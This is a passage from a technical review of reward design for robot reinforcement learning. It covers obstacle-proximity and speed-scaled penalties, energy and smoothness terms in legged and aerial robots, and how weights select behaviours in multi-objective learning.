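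The arm's inability to see the pillars doesn't seem to fully explain why it kept so little clearance. Hao gave the policy the pillars' positions and distances and trained 20 more seeds of each version. Without the proximity penalty, the arm still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at 55 mm. With the penalty, the rate was at most 1.2%. Weihing and Eivazi got a clearer benefit from a similar observation. When they added the distance from each link of the arm to the obstacle, the collision rate fell from 8% to 4.5%. Their obstacle appeared in a random place in each episode, and their reward already contained a proximity penalty. Knowing the distance to an obstacle is probably more useful when the reward depends on that distance.

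Hao also repeated the comparison with SAC and TD3, using 20 seeds for each. With the proximity and height penalties, the clearance was 54.0 mm for SAC and 64.3 mm for TD3, against 7.8 mm and 8.3 mm without them. At 55 mm, the safe success rates were about 85% with the penalties and 3% to 5% without. At the training radius, though, the rates were lower with the full reward, at 85.5% against 99.2% for SAC and 88.7% against 100% for TD3. The arm failed to learn to reach the target in two of the 20 seeds for each algorithm. Two other TD3 runs with the full reward had not converged, and Hao retrained them with more updates, so the true failure rate for TD3 may be higher.

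### What the extra clearance costs

With the full reward, the arm's path was 0.57 m long, about 19% longer than the 0.48 m path without the two penalties. The arm also missed more targets. At the training radius it never collided, but 5.7% of episodes ended before it reached the target. It reached 84% of targets at the far edge of the target area and 98% elsewhere, compared with 99% in both parts without the two penalties. The far targets are well outside the 8 cm zone where the proximity penalty applies, so the penalty doesn't directly discourage the arm from being there. Hao did not find the cause of the extra misses.

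During training, collisions stopped much earlier with the full reward than without the proximity and height penalties. With the full reward, the arm stopped colliding for good in all 30 seeds, and in half of them by the first checkpoint, at 15,000 steps. Without the two penalties, it did so in only 21 seeds within the 150,000 steps of training, typically after 120,000. A plausible reason is that the learner gets feedback from the proximity penalty as the arm approaches the pillar, but gets none from a collision penalty until the arm is inside it.

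For comparison, Hao programmed a classical planner that does no learning. At every step it adds a pull towards the target to a push away from each pillar and moves in the resulting direction. It uses the pillars' positions and radius, so it kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius and never collided. It reached 90% of the targets and missed the other 10% even when Hao switched off the push from the pillars. Its paths were 1.22 to 1.46 m long, more than twice the length of the learned ones. The learned policy did about as well as the planner on safe success, with less information and shorter paths, but only the planner could adjust to a thicker pillar.

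Hao varied the threshold and the weight separately, running ten seeds per setting. The results agree with the model of a ceiling and a weight.

| Threshold | Weight | Clearance | Clearance as a share of the threshold | Path length | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.5 | 25.3 mm | 63% | 0.522 m | 53.2% |
| 60 mm | 1.5 | 36.8 mm | 61% | 0.528 m | 81.8% |
| 80 mm | 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 58% | 0.581 m | 89.8% |
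| 100 mm | 1.5 | 56.5 mm | 57% | 0.600 m | 84.2% |
| 80 mm | 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 31% | 0.515 m | 51.8% |
| 80 mm | 3 | 67.8 mm | 85% | 0.764 m | 54.4% |

The average clearance stayed below the threshold in every setting. It changed almost in proportion to the threshold, while changing the weight altered the ratio of clearance to threshold. A designer who wants a particular clearance could therefore start with a threshold somewhat above it and adjust the weight. In the last row, three of the ten seeds failed to learn the task, and their policies may have inflated the averages for clearance and path length.

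The evidence is limited to one author and one simulated task, in which the layout never changes. This reward only lightly penalises going through a pillar, which accounts for part of the collapse at larger radii. Hao also did not compare his reward with constrained learning, which limits collisions instead of penalising them, or with training on pillars of varying radius, perhaps the most obvious way to prepare an arm for thicker pillars. He has published his code, trained policies and data for each seed, so other researchers can check the result.

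Weihing and Eivazi's benchmark suggests that the size of the obstacle in training matters even with a proximity penalty. Policies trained with an obstacle of 2.5 cm radius hit a 10 cm obstacle in 6.6% of episodes, compared with 4.1% for policies trained at 10 cm and 3.3% for those trained at 30 cm. This decline is much milder than the one Hao saw without a proximity penalty. But the tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this to the penalty, and Weihing and Eivazi did not train a version without it.

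### Penalties that depend on speed

Hao's quadratic penalty and Weihing and Eivazi's linear one both apply at every step, whatever the robot is doing. As a side effect, they reward hurrying past obstacles, because an arm that passes a pillar at half speed spends twice as many steps beside it and receives twice the penalty. Some drone rewards multiply the penalty by a speed instead.

*E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a manual of reward terms for drones that contains both kinds of penalty. One term is inversely proportional to the distance from the nearest obstacle plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. It has no distance threshold, so a larger weight always pushes the best path further out. The printed formula has a positive coefficient, which would reward closeness, presumably because a minus sign is missing. The other term multiplies a quadratic penalty, which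 applies within 1 m of the drone's body, by the speed at which the drone is approaching the obstacle. The manual adds a smooth barrier to this term.

*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) starts from a reward with a similar closing-speed penalty. Azad, Huang and Li objected that this penalty ignores sideways motion, so a drone can fly past an obstacle at full speed, very close to its surface, unpenalized. *ClearNav* adds a penalty equal to the drone's total speed multiplied by a factor that depends on distance. Beyond a small inner radius, this factor halves with every 35 cm of distance from the obstacle.

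The effect of these formulas on a path becomes clearer when the penalties are added up over a complete pass. The following calculation assumes a fixed obstacle, a single approach and no discounting. During the approach, the closing speed is the rate at which the clearance shrinks. If the penalty is the closing speed times (τ − d)², where τ is the threshold, its total is

(τ − d_min)³ / 3

where d_min is the smallest clearance on the path. The drone's speed and the time it spends beside the obstacle both drop out, so the drone pays once for how close it gets. This resembles a potential difference without the refund on the way out, so it can change the best path.

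A closeness penalty proportional to total speed is effectively a penalty for each metre flown near the obstacle, because flying at half speed halves the penalty per second but doubles the number of seconds.

| Penalty | Example | Slower pass on the same path | Robot stopped beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, per step | Weihing and Eivazi | larger total | pays at every step |
| Quadratic, per step | Hao | larger total | pays at every step |
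| Inverse distance, per step | Sun and colleagues | larger total | pays at every step |
| Closing speed × quadratic | Sun and colleagues | same total | pays nothing |
| Total speed × exponential | Azad and colleagues | same total | pays nothing |

Azad and colleagues introduced their term to make the drone slow down near obstacles. By this calculation, slowing down would not reduce the total penalty over a whole flight, but keeping farther from obstacles would. However, their training averages the penalty over a limited stretch of flight, and within such a stretch a slower drone does receive a smaller penalty. A designer who wants slower passes could use a penalty that grows faster than speed, such as one proportional to its square.

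Measurements by Azad and colleagues are consistent with this. On scenes like those used in training, the policies trained with and without the new term both reached the goal in about 99% of flights, at the same average speed of around 2.5 m/s. Azad and colleagues then tested both policies in four unfamiliar static layouts, with 512 flights per policy and the same commanded speeds. The policy trained with the new term had a collision rate of 2.6%, compared with 8.4% for the other, and flew faster, at 2.73 m/s instead of 2.04 m/s. These speeds are averages over whole flights, so the drone may still have slowed down beside obstacles. Azad and colleagues describe only one trained policy per reward, so part of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

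As in Hao's main comparison, performance under the training conditions barely differed, and the benefit appeared only when the obstacles changed. It did not extend reliably to moving obstacles. When obstacles crossed the drone's path at 1 m/s, the collision rate was 4.2% with the penalty and 16.7% without it. At 2 m/s, it was 45.8% with the penalty and 20.8% without it. These rates are rough because each comes from 24 flights, but there is also reason to expect the penalty to work less well with moving obstacles, since it depends on the current distance to the obstacle and not on where the obstacle is heading.

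### Rewarding the direction of movement

A reward can also use obstacles to recommend a direction, without charging for closeness as such. Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, trained an arm to reach targets among ten spheres. At each step they computed a reference direction, mainly by adding a pull towards the target to a push away from the nearest obstacle that grew as the distance shrank. With σ as the angle between this direction and the arm's actual movement, the reward was

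−λ · (distance to target) + 1.01 · (cos σ − 1)

The second term is zero if the arm moves in the reference direction and about −2 if it moves the opposite way. Even an arm very close to a sphere gets no penalty from this term if it moves in the reference direction. The weight λ, which multiplies the distance to the target, is normally 1 and rises to 2 during a collision, so the penalty for contact shrinks as the arm nears its target. At 5 cm from the target, a step in contact is penalised only 0.05 more than one without.

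In simulation, the direction term raised the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm reached the target without a collision. Over 100 trials, the rate rose from 62% to 75% when the policy observed obstacle distances only at the tip, though the average number of collisions also rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.8. When the policy observed distances along the arm, the success rate rose from 56% to 78% and average collisions fell from 9.8 to 3.5. Tests on a physical arm with two fixed obstacles showed no benefit. The success rate fell from 60% to 40% with observations at the tip and stayed at 70% with observations along the arm. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the fall amounts to two trials and may well be due to chance. The simulated gain is larger, but Ikeshima and colleagues do not report repeated training runs.

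### When the penalty is too strong

The clearance model might suggest that a very large proximity weight is harmless, because clearance levels off at the threshold. But this holds only if there is room to go around. Suppose the robot has to choose between a gap 20 cm wide and a detour. In the middle of the gap it is 10 cm from an obstacle on each side, so the two penalties add up to

2 · w · 0.2 · (1 − 0.1/0.2)² = 0.1w

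At a weight of 1, the penalty for crossing the gap equals the penalty for 10 cm of extra path. At a weight of 10, the robot should accept a detour of up to 1 m to avoid the gap. The same increase in weight moves a path around a single obstacle by only 4.4 cm. If the gap is the only way through, with a penalty of 2 for the path itself and a reward of 5 for arriving, crossing is worthwhile up to a weight of 30. Above that, the best policy is to stay still. A test with one obstacle in open space would not show the long detour or the failure to move.

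Hao's results may show the same effect. His two pillars stood about 64 mm apart at the training radius, so an arm midway between them would have had roughly 32 mm of clearance on each side. Arms trained with the proximity penalty had an average clearance of 47.9 mm, which implies that they mostly went around the outside of the pillars.

The clearest measured case of over-caution is Hao's setting with a weight of 3. Collisions almost disappeared, but in three of the ten seeds the arm reached at most 8% of the targets. This was probably a failure of learning, since staying away was not the best behaviour under that reward. In the running example, hovering near the target loses about 16, while driving straight through one pillar with a proximity weight of 3 would lose about 7 in proximity and collision penalties and then earn the success bonus. A path around the pillar would do better still.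 The arm may have met the penalties before it had found a way to the target, and then stopped approaching the pillars. Starting with a small weight and raising it later, as Knox and colleagues propose for collision penalties, might help.

Roboticists often pair a proximity penalty with a second term that keeps the robot moving. The navigation reward in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) combines a quadratic proximity penalty of up to 3 per step with a stalling penalty that grows with the time the robot has been stuck, up to a maximum of 2. On these two terms alone, a robot moving through a narrow passage is penalised less than one that has stalled in open space long enough to reach the maximum, as long as the moving robot's clearance is above about 18% of the distance at which the proximity penalty starts. In tighter passages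 the stalled robot is penalised less, so the incentive to enter has to come from the reward for progress.

*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns a car-like robot that can't move sideways and has to manoeuvre out of a dead end. The reward includes penalties of 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash, a bonus of 500 for escaping, and a small reward for driving and turning speed that is meant to discourage freezing. The speed reward has to stay small compared with the bonus, or the robot could do better by driving back and forth than by escaping, much as the bicycle agent did by circling.

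Timid behaviour can also arise without a proximity penalty. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes a drone that has to tilt to fit through tilted gaps. For gaps that require it to pitch, the reward for passing through shrinks as the difference between the drone's angle and the gap's grows, falling to 37% of its full value at 20 degrees. Without this reduction, training tended to produce a conservative policy.

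In a crowd, the form of the penalty determines whether stopping helps. A robot penalised for every step it spends near people keeps losing reward if it stops among them, so stopping there doesn't help, though waiting at the edge may. If the penalty is scaled by the robot's own speed, a stopped robot loses nothing however close people come. Stopping is then the best choice whenever the penalties for the remaining journey would exceed the reward for arriving, unless the robot also loses enough reward for taking time or stalling. This is a deduction from the formulas. The results with Hao's two pillars and the drones' static obstacles can't confirm it, because people react to the robot and often make room for it.

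A robot may also stop near obstacles for a reason other than the proximity penalty. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Su and Aouf, 2026) describes drones that get stuck in mazes. A reward for getting closer to the goal gives no useful guidance when the only way out leads along a corridor and away from the goal. Su and Aouf therefore adjust the reward when the drone's range sensor detects a constrained passage, and a separate routine takes over steering when it detects that the drone is stuck. Lowering the proximity weight would not help such a drone, because the goal-distance term is holding it back.

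## How do terms for effort, smoothness and speed change the way a robot moves?

A four-legged robot can trot, bound or shuffle at the same speed, and a one-legged robot can hop at the same speed in more than one style. A reward for speed alone hardly distinguishes between them. Designers of walking robots often use a tracking reward such as

r = exp(−(v − v_cmd)² / 0.25)

where v is the robot's speed and v_cmd is the speed an operator has asked for, both in m/s. The reward is 1 at exactly the commanded speed and 0.37 at an error of 0.5 m/s. Every gait that holds the speed equally well earns the same. The gait that the robot learns then depends on chance differences between training runs, on which gait is easiest to find, and on secondary terms for effort and smoothness.

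In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, with and without a penalty on mechanical power. The average speed error was almost the same, at 0.19 m/s with the penalty and 0.17 m/s without it, but the gait changed. Without the penalty, the robot bounded, with all four feet off the ground 22% to 26% of the time. With it, the robot trotted, moving diagonally opposite legs together and always keeping at least one foot on the ground.

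### Energy penalties and gait

Horses use different amounts of energy at a given speed depending on whether they walk, trot or gallop. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to minimise mechanical energy, without programming a gait. The robots walked, trotted or bounced depending on the speed, and their steps became irregular on rough ground. The robots' energy use varied with speed in much the same way as a horse's.

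Kordos and colleagues isolated the energy term more carefully, with 12 seeds for each main version of the training set-up. Their penalty is

λ · Σ |torque × joint velocity|

summed over the joints, which gives the mechanical power in watts times a weight λ. The weight rises from 0 to 0.008 over the first 12,000 training iterations. Apart from this penalty, the reward contains only tracking terms, worth up to 1 for velocity and 0.5 for turning. The cost of transport in the table is the energy used divided by the robot's weight times the distance, measured on flat ground. The terrain level is the difficulty the robot reached in training.

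| Training set-up | Speed error | Terrain level | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power penalty | 0.17 m/s | 3.7 | 1.18 |
| Power penalty | 0.19 m/s | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Power penalty and gait rules | 0.23 m/s | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| Power penalty, no terrain map | 0.54 m/s | 1.4 | not measured |

The penalty cut the cost of transport by 76%, but the robot mastered only easier terrain. When Kordos and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, larger values reduced both energy use and the terrain level the robot reached. The gait rules in the third row limit how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground at once. These rules kept the robot bounding, so it used more energy than it did without the rules.

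The last row shows that the penalty's effect depends on what the robot can observe. With a map of the terrain, the robot lifted its feet 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground. Without the map, it could not tell when a high step was worth the energy, and it learned to hold one front leg out and feel for obstacles.

Unlike the robots of Fu and colleagues, this one trotted at every speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest that this may be because they penalise energy use per second rather than per metre. Some arithmetic supports this. At 0.2 m/s, a 15 kg robot with a cost of transport of 0.28 uses about 8 W, which gives a penalty of 0.066 per step. Walking with a fifth less energy would reduce this penalty by only 0.013, compared with a tracking reward of up to 1.5, so there is little incentive to change gait.

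The trot also worked better on a physical Go2. Both policies succeeded in all five trials on flat ground. On a course with 10 and 20 cm steps and a ramp down, the trotting policy, which was trained with the penalty, succeeded in four out of five trials. The bounding policy failed all five, even though it had done better on rough terrain in simulation. Kordos and colleagues suspected that bounding leaves little margin for errors in timing. When they added a 20 ms delay to the simulated controls, the bounding robot's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the trotting robot's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

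### Three smoothness penalties on a drone

An energy penalty affects smoothness only indirectly, so designers often penalise abrupt commands as well. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to fly around obstacles to a goal. The policy commands a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turn rate about 12 times a second. Jerky commands may score well in a simulator with idealised physics, but on a real drone they strain the rotors and make the drone harder to control.

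The reward penalises the turn rate u in three ways. The changes in the second and third rows must be absolute values, because signed changes would mostly cancel over a flight, as differences in a potential function do. Dutta and colleagues removed one penalty at a time and retrained the policy after each removal.

| Penalty | Amount at each step | Weight | Oscillation in the turn rate after removal |
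|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | u² | 0.04 | large and fast |
| Acceleration | change in u | 0.00005 | large and slow |
| Jerk | change in the change in u | 0.001 | small and fast |

The weights explain two of these results. If the turn rate flips between +A and −A at every step, the penalties are 0.04A² for magnitude, 0.004A for jerk and 0.0001A for acceleration. When A is 1 rad/s, the magnitude penalty is ten times the jerk penalty, so removing it leaves large, fast swings lightly penalised. The jerk penalty is larger when A is below 0.1 rad/s, so removing that one has the same effect on small, fast swings.

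The acceleration result is harder to explain. The penalty is tiny for fast swings and even smaller for slow ones, so removing it should hardly affect the turn rate. The penalty also covers the two speed commands, which might affect the turn rate indirectly. But Dutta and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for each version, so the slow oscillation may be partly due to chance.

Removing any of the three penalties increased the average angular jerk over 1,000 simulated flights, though Dutta and colleagues show this only in a chart. They give no success rates for the policies trained without one of the penalties, so it is unclear whether the resulting oscillations caused any crashes. The policy with all three penalties reached the goal in 989 of 1,000 simulated flights at a maximum speed of 3 m/s, and in 878 at 6 m/s.

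It also succeeded in all 24 flights on a real drone about ten times as heavy as the simulated one. A flight counted as a success if the drone's own positioning system placed it within 1 m of the goal. In the 18 flights that relied on camera-based positioning, the drone actually stopped an average of 2.27 m away. This error came from the positioning system and is weak evidence of how smoothly the drone flew.

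### Why smoother control can react more slowly

The usual smoothness penalty for legged robots, as *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives it, is a weight times the squared change in the action from one step to the next:

w · ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

Penalizing the squared change in action from one step to the next discourages fast control. At 50 steps per second, a command that oscillates ten times a second incurs about 88 times the penalty of an equally large one that oscillates once a second. The penalty therefore suppresses vibration, but it also applies to a sudden correction after a push or a stumble. Changing the action by some amount in a single step incurs ten times the penalty of spreading the same change evenly over ten steps.

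A simple model shows how much this delays a reaction. Suppose a disturbance makes the current action wrong, and the reward at each step loses the squared error plus w times the squared change in the action. Without discounting, the best policy leaves the same fraction ρ of the error after every step, where

w = ρ / (1 − ρ)²

| Weight w | Error left after each step | Time to remove 90% of the error, at 50 steps per second |
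|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.02 s |
| 1 | 38% | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 73% | 0.16 s |
| 100 | 90% | 0.48 s |

At the highest weight, a robot walking at 1 m/s travels almost half a metre before it has largely corrected its action. These weights are relative to the penalty for error, so they can't be compared with the weights in published rewards.

If the penalty is proportional to the absolute change instead of its square, a single correction incurs the same total penalty whether it takes one step or ten. Vibration still incurs a larger penalty because every reversal adds to the total. A designer who wants to suppress vibration without slowing down corrections could therefore try an absolute penalty. The drone's acceleration penalty has this form, but its jerk penalty favours gradual changes.

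Leaving out the penalty on changes in the action can do more harm than a slow reaction. *Acrobotics* (2025), a study of a four-legged robot on an obstacle course, tested policies after 5,000 training iterations. It found that the penalties on torque and on changes in the action were both crucial to success, while removing the penalties on joint acceleration and on changes in torque made no real difference. It suggests that the coefficients of these last two were too small. The coefficient for torque changes was a million times smaller than the one for action changes.

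A term with a small coefficient can still be large, because the quantities have different units. The reward in *Bridge the Gap* (2025) gives squared joint acceleration a weight of only 0.00000025. But at 800 rad/s², the limit that Kordos and colleagues set for their robot, a single joint would incur a penalty of 0.16 per step. Designers need to compare the sizes of the terms while the robot is moving, not just the weights.

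### How a smoothness term made a robot lift its feet

The effect of a smoothness penalty can be hard to predict from its formula. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with a wheel at the end of each leg. Under the manufacturer's controller, its legs slowly spread outwards as it rolled, which put a growing load on the hip motors. In a test at 1 m/s, the robot overheated and shut down after 34 minutes.

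Matsuzawa and colleagues could not easily penalise heat directly, because motors take tens of minutes to heat up and a training episode lasted 40 seconds. They thought that lifting the feet regularly would return the hips to their normal position, and they looked for a reward that would encourage this. One term penalises differences in torque between the four legs. The other penalises the curvature of each action over time:

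|second difference| / (1 + first difference²)^(3/2)

The first difference is the change in the action since the previous step, and the second difference is the change in the first difference. The denominator makes the penalty smaller when the action is changing quickly, so large, steady movements are penalised much less than small, jittery ones.

An earlier policy for rough terrain was trained with a weight of 0.01 on the torque term and 0.1 on the curvature term, and the robot rolled with its wheels almost always on the ground. The new policy was trained with weights of 0.03 and 0.5, along with easier terrain and other changes. With this policy, the robot lifted each foot about twice a second, and each wheel was on the ground only about 60% of the time.

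To find out which change mattered, Matsuzawa and colleagues retrained the new policy with some of the old settings, using three seeds per version. The robot rolled in all three seeds when both weights were at their old values. It still lifted its feet when only the torque weight was reduced. When only the curvature weight was reduced, it rolled in one seed and training collapsed in the other two. The two terms together seem to cause the stepping, though three seeds are too few to separate their effects.

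The smoothness penalty produced stepping, which is surprising because a robot that rolled with still legs would incur almost no curvature penalty. This may be because the wheels can't steer. The robot has to lift its feet to turn or move sideways, and a regular step may be smoother than repeatedly starting and stopping.

The stepping solved the overheating by moving load from the hips to other joints. Compared with the manufacturer's controller, the mean squared torque at each hip fell from 20.5 to 7.8 N²m², but the sum across the four joint types rose from 40.3 to 46.3. The hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C in a 51-minute test. A penalty on total squared torque, a common way to discourage effort, would have favoured the manufacturer's gait, which overheated the hips.

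### Rewards for speed

Rewarding speed towards a goal may not make a robot move faster. Dutta and colleagues' reward includes a term equal to the drone's speed towards the goal divided by 8,000. Over a whole flight, this term adds a fixed reward per metre, so a direct flight of 25 m earns about 0.037 at any speed. A penalty of 0.001 per step does encourage faster flight, because it totals about 0.10 for the same distance at 3 m/s and 0.20 at 1.5 m/s. Discounting also encourages it by making an early arrival more valuable.

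Raising the weight of a tracking reward, which penalises the wrong speed, doesn't necessarily improve the tracking. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent adjusted the reward for a four-legged robot over many training runs. When the agent raised the two tracking weights to 8 and 4, the total reward rose to 174.1, but the speed error was 0.282, compared with about 0.27 in earlier runs. The total rose at least partly because a larger weight gives a higher score for the same movement. The increase in error is small enough to be due to chance.

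### Standing still as the cheapest policy

A robot that stands still produces no mechanical power, has no joint acceleration and doesn't change its actions, so standing still is the best policy if the penalties on movement are too large. The table applies Kordos and colleagues' reward to a 15 kg robot commanded to move forward at 1 m/s. It assumes that both gaits track the command perfectly and use the average energy measured on flat ground. It leaves out the limits on torque and other quantities.

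| Power weight λ | Bound | Trot | Stand still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.52 | bound or trot |
| 0.002 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 0.52 | trot |
| 0.008 | 0.11 | 1.17 | 0.52 | trot |
| 0.03 | −3.71 | 0.26 | 0.52 | stand still |

Standing still earns 0.5 for correctly not turning and almost nothing for speed. It scores higher than bounding once the weight reaches about 0.006, and higher than trotting once it reaches about 0.024. At the final weight of 0.008, a robot that had learned only to bound would score higher by stopping. This may be why raising the weight gradually helps, since it gives the robot time to learn to trot.

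The penalty slows the robot even when it keeps walking. If the energy used per metre is constant, the best policy at a weight of 0.008 walks about 4 cm/s slower than commanded and stands still when the commanded speed is below 4 cm/s. At a weight of 0.02, the shortfall is about 11 cm/s. A designer who tested only fast commands might not notice that the robot fails to respond to slow ones.

An energy reward weight that works for one robot may be too high for a heavier one, which uses more power at the same speed and cost of transport. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), an AlienGo robot trained with an energy weight of 0.5 sank into a crouch because its motors did not produce enough torque to support it. The smaller Go1 had walked stably with similar rewards at weights of up to 1.0. The study's own method uses the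 energy reward only to adjust the gait and leaves balance to a separate policy. Removing the energy reward from that method increased the cost of transport at every speed tested.

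## How do weights select one behaviour, and do constraints or sets of policies avoid the choice?

A small change in a weight can leave a robot's route exactly as it was or replace it with a different one. Suppose a mobile robot can reach its goal by two routes. One goes through a gap and is 10 m long, with 4 m of it inside a penalised zone around some obstacles. The other is a detour of 13 m that stays clear of the zone. If every metre costs 1 and every metre in the zone costs an extra w, the total costs are

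gap: 10 + 4w

detour: 13

The two routes have equal cost at w = 0.75. Raising the weight from 0.74 to 0.76 switches the best route from the gap to the detour. The lowest cost rises only from 12.96 to 13.00, but the distance travelled in the zone drops from 4 m to zero. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.7, a much larger change, doesn't affect the route.

A graph shows why the choice jumps. Each route is a point, with its length on one axis and its metres in the zone on the other. Combinations with the same total cost lie on a straight line, and the weight sets the line's slope. The best route is the first point the line touches as it moves outwards from zero cost. Changing the weight tilts the line, but the choice stays the same until the line touches both points at once. Tilting it further moves the choice to the other point.

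Behaviour changes gradually with the weights if there is a continuous range of good compromises. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Friedman and Fontaine (2018) used a particle that starts 90 units from its goal and controls its acceleration, up to a maximum of 1. Each time step incurs a time penalty of 1 and a fuel penalty equal to the size of the acceleration. The weights on the two penalties add up to 1. The best plan is to accelerate fully, coast and then brake fully, and the weights determine how long the particle coasts. The table gives the best plan for four choices of weights, calculated in continuous time.

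| Weight on time | Top speed | Travel time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 19.1 | 17.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 43.5 | 4.4 |

The clearance around a single obstacle varied gradually for the same reason. Raising a proximity weight can therefore widen the path gradually and then, at some value, switch the robot to a route round the other side of the building, all within one task.

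### Compromises that no weight selects

A third route is 12 m long, with 2 m in the zone. It is shorter than the detour and has less distance in the zone than the gap route, so neither beats it on both counts. Its cost is 12 + 2w, which is lower than the gap route's only if w is above 1 and lower than the detour's only if w is below 0.5, so no weight selects it. If it were 11.2 m long, still with 2 m in the zone, it would be the best choice for weights between 0.6 and 0.9.

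The same thing happens with three policies whose values on two objectives are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight of u on the first objective and 1 − u on the second, they score 10u, 10(1 − u) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never scores highest. A robot that picks one of the first two policies at random before each episode averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, but each episode still gets either (10, 0) or (0, 10).

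Whether a good average is enough depends on what the user cares about. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) distinguish two criteria in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. One applies the user's utility function to the average returns, and the other averages the utility of each episode. Suppose the utility is the lower of the two objectives' returns. The random mixture then scores 5 by the first criterion and 0 by the second, because every episode returns zero on one objective. The balanced policy scores 4 by both. The first criterion suits a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over a year, while the second suits a patient choosing a treatment, who gains nothing from other patients' good outcomes. A robot working near people seems closer to the patient's case.

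*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends mixing because it can give fairer averages than any deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) object to judging policies by averages alone. They extend Pareto optimality to the whole distribution of returns and give autonomous driving as a case where this matters.

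In Space Traders, the test problem that Ding and colleagues used, no weights select the preferred policy. A ship has to deliver goods and return as fast as possible, with at least an 88% chance of success. The best deterministic policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. A faster policy succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units, and a slower one succeeds 100% of the time and takes 22. Using the slower policy for a third of trips and the faster one for the rest also succeeds 90% of the time, but takes 13 units on average. Because this mixture is better than the preferred policy, at least one of the two policies in it scores higher than the preferred policy for any weights.

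### What randomised policies add

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if policies may choose actions at random, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives. This is because the set of achievable value vectors is then convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Weighted sums, which many researchers have blamed for missing parts of the front, are therefore not the obstacle for such policies. The proof covers stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, discounting and no end.

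This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' claim that weighted sums can't reach concave parts of a front, if the claim is about deterministic policies. The point (4, 4) is on the front when only deterministic policies are allowed, but not once the robot can randomise, because (5, 5) beats it.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, later showed that the set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state. This result applies to finite, discounted tasks in which any state can be the starting state. In the route example, the one state is the fork where the robot turns towards the gap or the detour, so even the smallest change to a deterministic policy can alter the whole route.

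*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same structure when the aim is a low average cost per step. It adds that with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal for any utility that strictly improves whenever one objective does. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the set remains a convex polytope under safety constraints, as long as the designer allows all policies that choose actions at random with probabilities set by the current state.

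Robots have continuous states, which these finite models leave out. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that in discounted tasks with bounded rewards, where no single state has a positive probability, every randomised policy has a deterministic policy with the same values. The set of values that deterministic policies can achieve is therefore again convex. A deterministic policy can use the exact state in place of a coin flip. For example, the robot could take the gap whenever the fourth decimal of its starting position is even. A neural network trained on returns is unlikely to learn such a rule.

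The theorems are hard to use in practice, even when their conditions hold. Lu and colleagues point out that for almost all weights, the optimum is a corner of the polytope. In the route example, mixtures are optimal only when the weight is exactly 0.75. At that weight all mixtures score equally, so the weight can't specify how often the robot should take each route.

Continuous control also limits how a policy can randomise. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that policies for continuous actions typically output either a single action or a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around one value. Suppose the gap is 30 degrees to the left and the detour 30 degrees to the right. A Gaussian centred between them mostly steers the robot straight ahead, into whatever separates the two routes.

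Lu and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, of the kind that SAC already uses. The best policy then changes smoothly with the weights. If the bonus applies only to the choice at the fork and has a coefficient α, the best probability of taking the gap is

P(gap) = 1 / (1 + exp((4w − 3) / α))

At α = 0.1, the robot takes the gap 60% of the time at a weight of 0.74 and 40% of the time at 0.76. This probability falls from 90% to 10% as the weight rises from about 0.70 to 0.81. Raising the weight gradually changes how often the robot takes each route, rather than gradually changing the route itself.

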